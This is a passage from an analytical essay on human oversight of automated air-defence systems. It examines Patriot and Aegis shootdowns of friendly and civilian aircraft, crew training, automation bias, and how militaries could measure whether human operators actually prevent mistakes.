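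The standby order was meant to add human consent to an automatic system, but the officer who gave that consent didn't realise he was giving it. An Army board wanted to reprimand him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

In a classified finding quoted by Hawley, the board also criticised the Army for training that emphasised "rote drills" over judgment. It thought the Army should not have given such a lethal weapon to crews with so little preparation. Tests before the war had already shown that the system could misclassify aircraft, but operators' training did not include the warnings. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended giving operators more control over engagements and training them on confusing, surprising scenarios. It attributed the shootdowns to a chain of human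 and machine failures and also faulted Patriot's displays and software, according to the CSET brief.

### When a human decision adds nothing

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began studying Patriot in the late 1970s, argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Once the machine does the routine work, the operator mainly has to watch for rare mistakes. People do this badly, especially after long uneventful periods, and their own skills fade. When the machine makes a mistake, they lack both a clear picture of the situation and the ability to challenge the machine, so they approve what it proposes. Even if the rules require a person's consent, that person's control is nominal because the launch depends on the machine's classification. Changing the formal rules will not fix this.

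The argument fits the Tornado case well. Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in a 1992 paper, an updated version of which later appeared in *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). A member of the Army's investigating team told him that the original had predicted everything that went wrong. But Hawley acknowledges that his field is much better at predicting what kinds of error will occur than how often. He was also judging an institution that had ignored his advice.

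Hawley's remedy is less convincing than his diagnosis. He calls for longer training with harder cases, but he also writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise near-autonomous weapons. If even well-trained people monitor poorly, more training may reduce the problem without solving it. The Army could test this by showing the same false tracks to crews with different amounts of training and counting how many each crew rejects. In 2017, Hawley reported that crews in operational tests still made mistakes like those of 2003, particularly when the tests departed from the script.

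### How the Army and the Navy ran similar machines

The CSET brief compares Patriot with Aegis because the two systems have similar capabilities but the Army and the Navy taught their crews to treat them differently.

| | Army and Patriot | Navy and Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred way of working | Automatic mode, the default in 2002 guidance | People identify tracks, even when automatic functions are on |
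| Attitude in training | React quickly and trust the system | Parts of the system may fail, and the crew is responsible |
| People involved | Small crews, often with inexperienced staff in key posts | Several qualified officers and sailors |
| Failure that followed | Crews acted on false classifications | A crew overlooked correct data |

In both services a person could refuse to fire. A Patriot crew in semi-automatic mode had the same formal power as Rogers, since nothing would launch without its approval. But the Army's crews had little practice questioning Patriot, while the officer advising Rogers trusted his shipmates more than his screen. A policy requiring a human to decide would not have prevented the Tornado shootdown or the destruction of Flight 655.

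Standing rules also determine what crews do when they are unsure what a contact is. A 1991 Navy training manual quoted in the brief warns that IFF equipment may malfunction, but says that if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The Navy preferred human judgment, yet it still gave crews a default that favoured firing. A machine programmed with the same default would mistake an airliner with a broken transponder for an enemy, just as a crew following the manual would.

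This comparison can't isolate the effect of training, because there were only a few accidents, they happened 15 years apart, and the crews faced different threats. The manual also dates from after Flight 655, so it may reflect lessons the Navy learned from that accident. And the Vincennes did not fully meet the Navy's ideal, because the officer who coordinated its air defence had not completed his qualification for that post.

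### Crews without the wider picture

In two later disasters, crews seem to have fired mobile launchers without the wider radar picture that could have shown them an airliner. On 17 July 2014, a Buk missile fired from territory held by pro-Russian separatists destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. Bode and Watts report that a Buk battery normally includes a command vehicle and a separate radar vehicle, but that this launcher was apparently operating alone. More than ten Ukrainian military aircraft had been shot down in the area in the previous four weeks, so the crew may have mistaken the Boeing for a Ukrainian military transport. It is still unclear whether the launcher was in an automatic mode. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murder for their part in supplying and deploying the missile. Russia denies involvement.

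On 8 January 2020 an Iranian Tor-M1 crew fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran had just attacked bases in Iraq that housed US troops, and its air defences had received several warnings of incoming cruise missiles. An Iranian commander said the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors and had about ten seconds to decide. Iran's civil aviation authority later reported that the crew had moved the launcher without properly realigning its radar, so the airliner appeared to be coming from the wrong direction. Bode and Watts think the crew was probably operating the system manually, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software should not have confused them.

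If they are right, Flight 752 is evidence against relying on a human decision under these conditions. Software that compared the target's speed and height with those of a cruise missile might have stopped the shot. Bode and Watts instead argue that officials who blame "human error" overlook how the weapon's speed and limited display made the operator's task almost impossible. They want international law to require that operators understand the system and the situation, and have a real chance to question the choice of target before firing. These conditions are reasonable, but a study of accidents cannot show how often operators fail to meet them. Bode and Watts published the study with Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, and they support a treaty on autonomous weapons.

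### Recent friendly fire

Better equipment has not ended such mistakes. On 22 December 2024 USS Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, shot down an F/A-18 that was returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected safely. The Navy's investigation, released a year later, found that returning jets had been mistaken for anti-ship cruise missiles, that the captain poorly understood the situation, and that his decision to fire was wrong.

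Four US fighters have been lost to apparent friendly fire in this year's war with Iran, according to Abraham's Gulf News article *Iran war* (2026). One pilot ejected after a mistaken Kuwaiti attack, and about a month later a missile hit another jet he was flying over Iran, according to unnamed sources in CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026). US Central Command attributed the latest loss, an F-16 downed on 4 December, to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", as quoted in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

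| Engagement | What the machine contributed | How the decision to fire was made |
|---|---|---|
| Flight 655, 1988 | Accurate track data, plus a code from another aircraft | The captain decided |
| Tornado, 2003 | A false classification | The crew launched, but accounts of the mode differ |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A false missile track | Automatically, once a launcher was ready |
| Flight 17, 2014 | Unclear | Unclear |
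| Flight 752, 2020 | A radar picture with the wrong bearing | Probably by the operator, in manual mode |
| F/A-18, 2024 | An incomplete picture of friendly aircraft | The captain decided |
| Kuwaiti incident and F-16, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |

The 2003 shootdown of an F/A-18 is the only clear case of a machine firing without anyone intending it to. In the other engagements whose details are known, a person decided to fire, sometimes because of bad information from a machine. This does not show that automatic fire is safer, because crews may rarely use it when civilian or friendly aircraft are nearby, which gives it fewer chances to hit them.

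### When attacks come faster than people can respond

Delegation is most justified when a crew has no time to approve each shot. Hawley and colleagues report that Patriot successfully engaged ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars while operators monitored it in automatic mode. Analysts dispute how well the system performed in 1991, but nine of its 11 engagements in 2003 destroyed missiles that could have killed soldiers or civilians.

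Suppose 20 missiles will arrive within a minute, and a crew needs 10 seconds to check each one. The crew can approve only six shots, leaving 14 missiles that nobody fires at. An automatic system could fire at all 20. If five friendly aircraft are nearby and the system has a 2% chance of shooting at each, it will hit at most 0.1 friendly aircraft on average. Most commanders would accept that risk. But on a day with 200 friendly flights and no missiles, the same setting could destroy an average of up to four friendly aircraft.

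Whether a machine should be allowed to fire automatically can therefore change from one hour to the next. Patriot was badly suited to such changes because its automatic mode gave operators few ways to adjust what it would attack. Its automatic logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was no risk of hitting airliners. A system that lets crews restrict automatic fire to certain areas, speeds and directions is easier to use safely. Those restrictions would not have saved the F/A-18 if the false track had met every condition, so automatic fire should also require confirmation from an independent sensor where time allows.

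Taking authority away after an accident carries its own risk. After the second Patriot shootdown, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, but if they had, more people might have died because of the new rule than died in the two shootdowns that prompted it.

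Someone still has to decide when to switch automatic mode on and off. There is more time for that decision than for a decision to fire, and a commander can base it on intelligence, flight schedules and the number of friendly aircraft in the area. An order to use automatic mode is also easier to review afterwards than a decision to fire made in ten seconds. But a setting chosen for one attack may stay on after the attack ends, just as using Patriot's automatic mode became a habit after the 1991 war.

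### The mistakes that crews prevented

Accident reports begin with a shootdown, so they seldom count the times an operator held fire after a machine misclassified a friendly aircraft, or the times a crew nearly fired at an airliner but held back because of the machine's data. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of such close calls with Patriot in 1991, but anecdotes can't show how often they happened. Rogers held fire when Flight 655 was 20 miles away, and few people would have learned of this if the aircraft had turned away at 15 miles.

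The 18% fratricide rate has the same weakness. It measures the share of Patriot's shots that hit friendly aircraft, not the share of tracked friendly aircraft that Patriot fired on. The rate would be the same whether crews had correctly refused to fire at 50 other misclassified aircraft or at none, though in the first case they were a valuable check that failed once or twice, and in the second they were no check at all. With only 11 engagements, the underlying rate could also have been anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

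The Navy's count of 150 challenges in a month is a rare example of the missing data. US ships challenged two airliners that month, June 1988. About 1,775 airliners crossed the region in one week of July, so if June was similar, nearly 8,000 crossed that month. Crews therefore left almost all airliners alone, although many never came near a warship. A better count would include every track that a crew or machine labelled a possible threat, whether or not anyone challenged it.

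To measure what crews add, a military would need to log the machine's classification of each track, the crew's own label, the mode in use and the final decision. It could then compare these with what the aircraft turned out to be. This is easier than in a bail court, because most aircraft land and their operators can identify them within hours. Intentions are harder to establish, since an attacker that turned back may look the same as a patrol. The logs should also record what senior officers had on their screens. After Flight 655, investigators could reconstruct many operators' actions, but not those of Rogers or his air-threat adviser, because nobody could extract the data from their displays.

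Because errors are rare, there would still be too few cases to study, so exercises have to supply more. The Navy's investigators suggested flying some target drones like airliners, with civilian transponder codes, among simulated attackers. A military could test a crew alone, the machine in automatic mode, and a crew working with the machine on the same mix of aircraft. It should count missed attackers as well as harmless aircraft shot down, because otherwise a crew that never fired would appear to make no errors.
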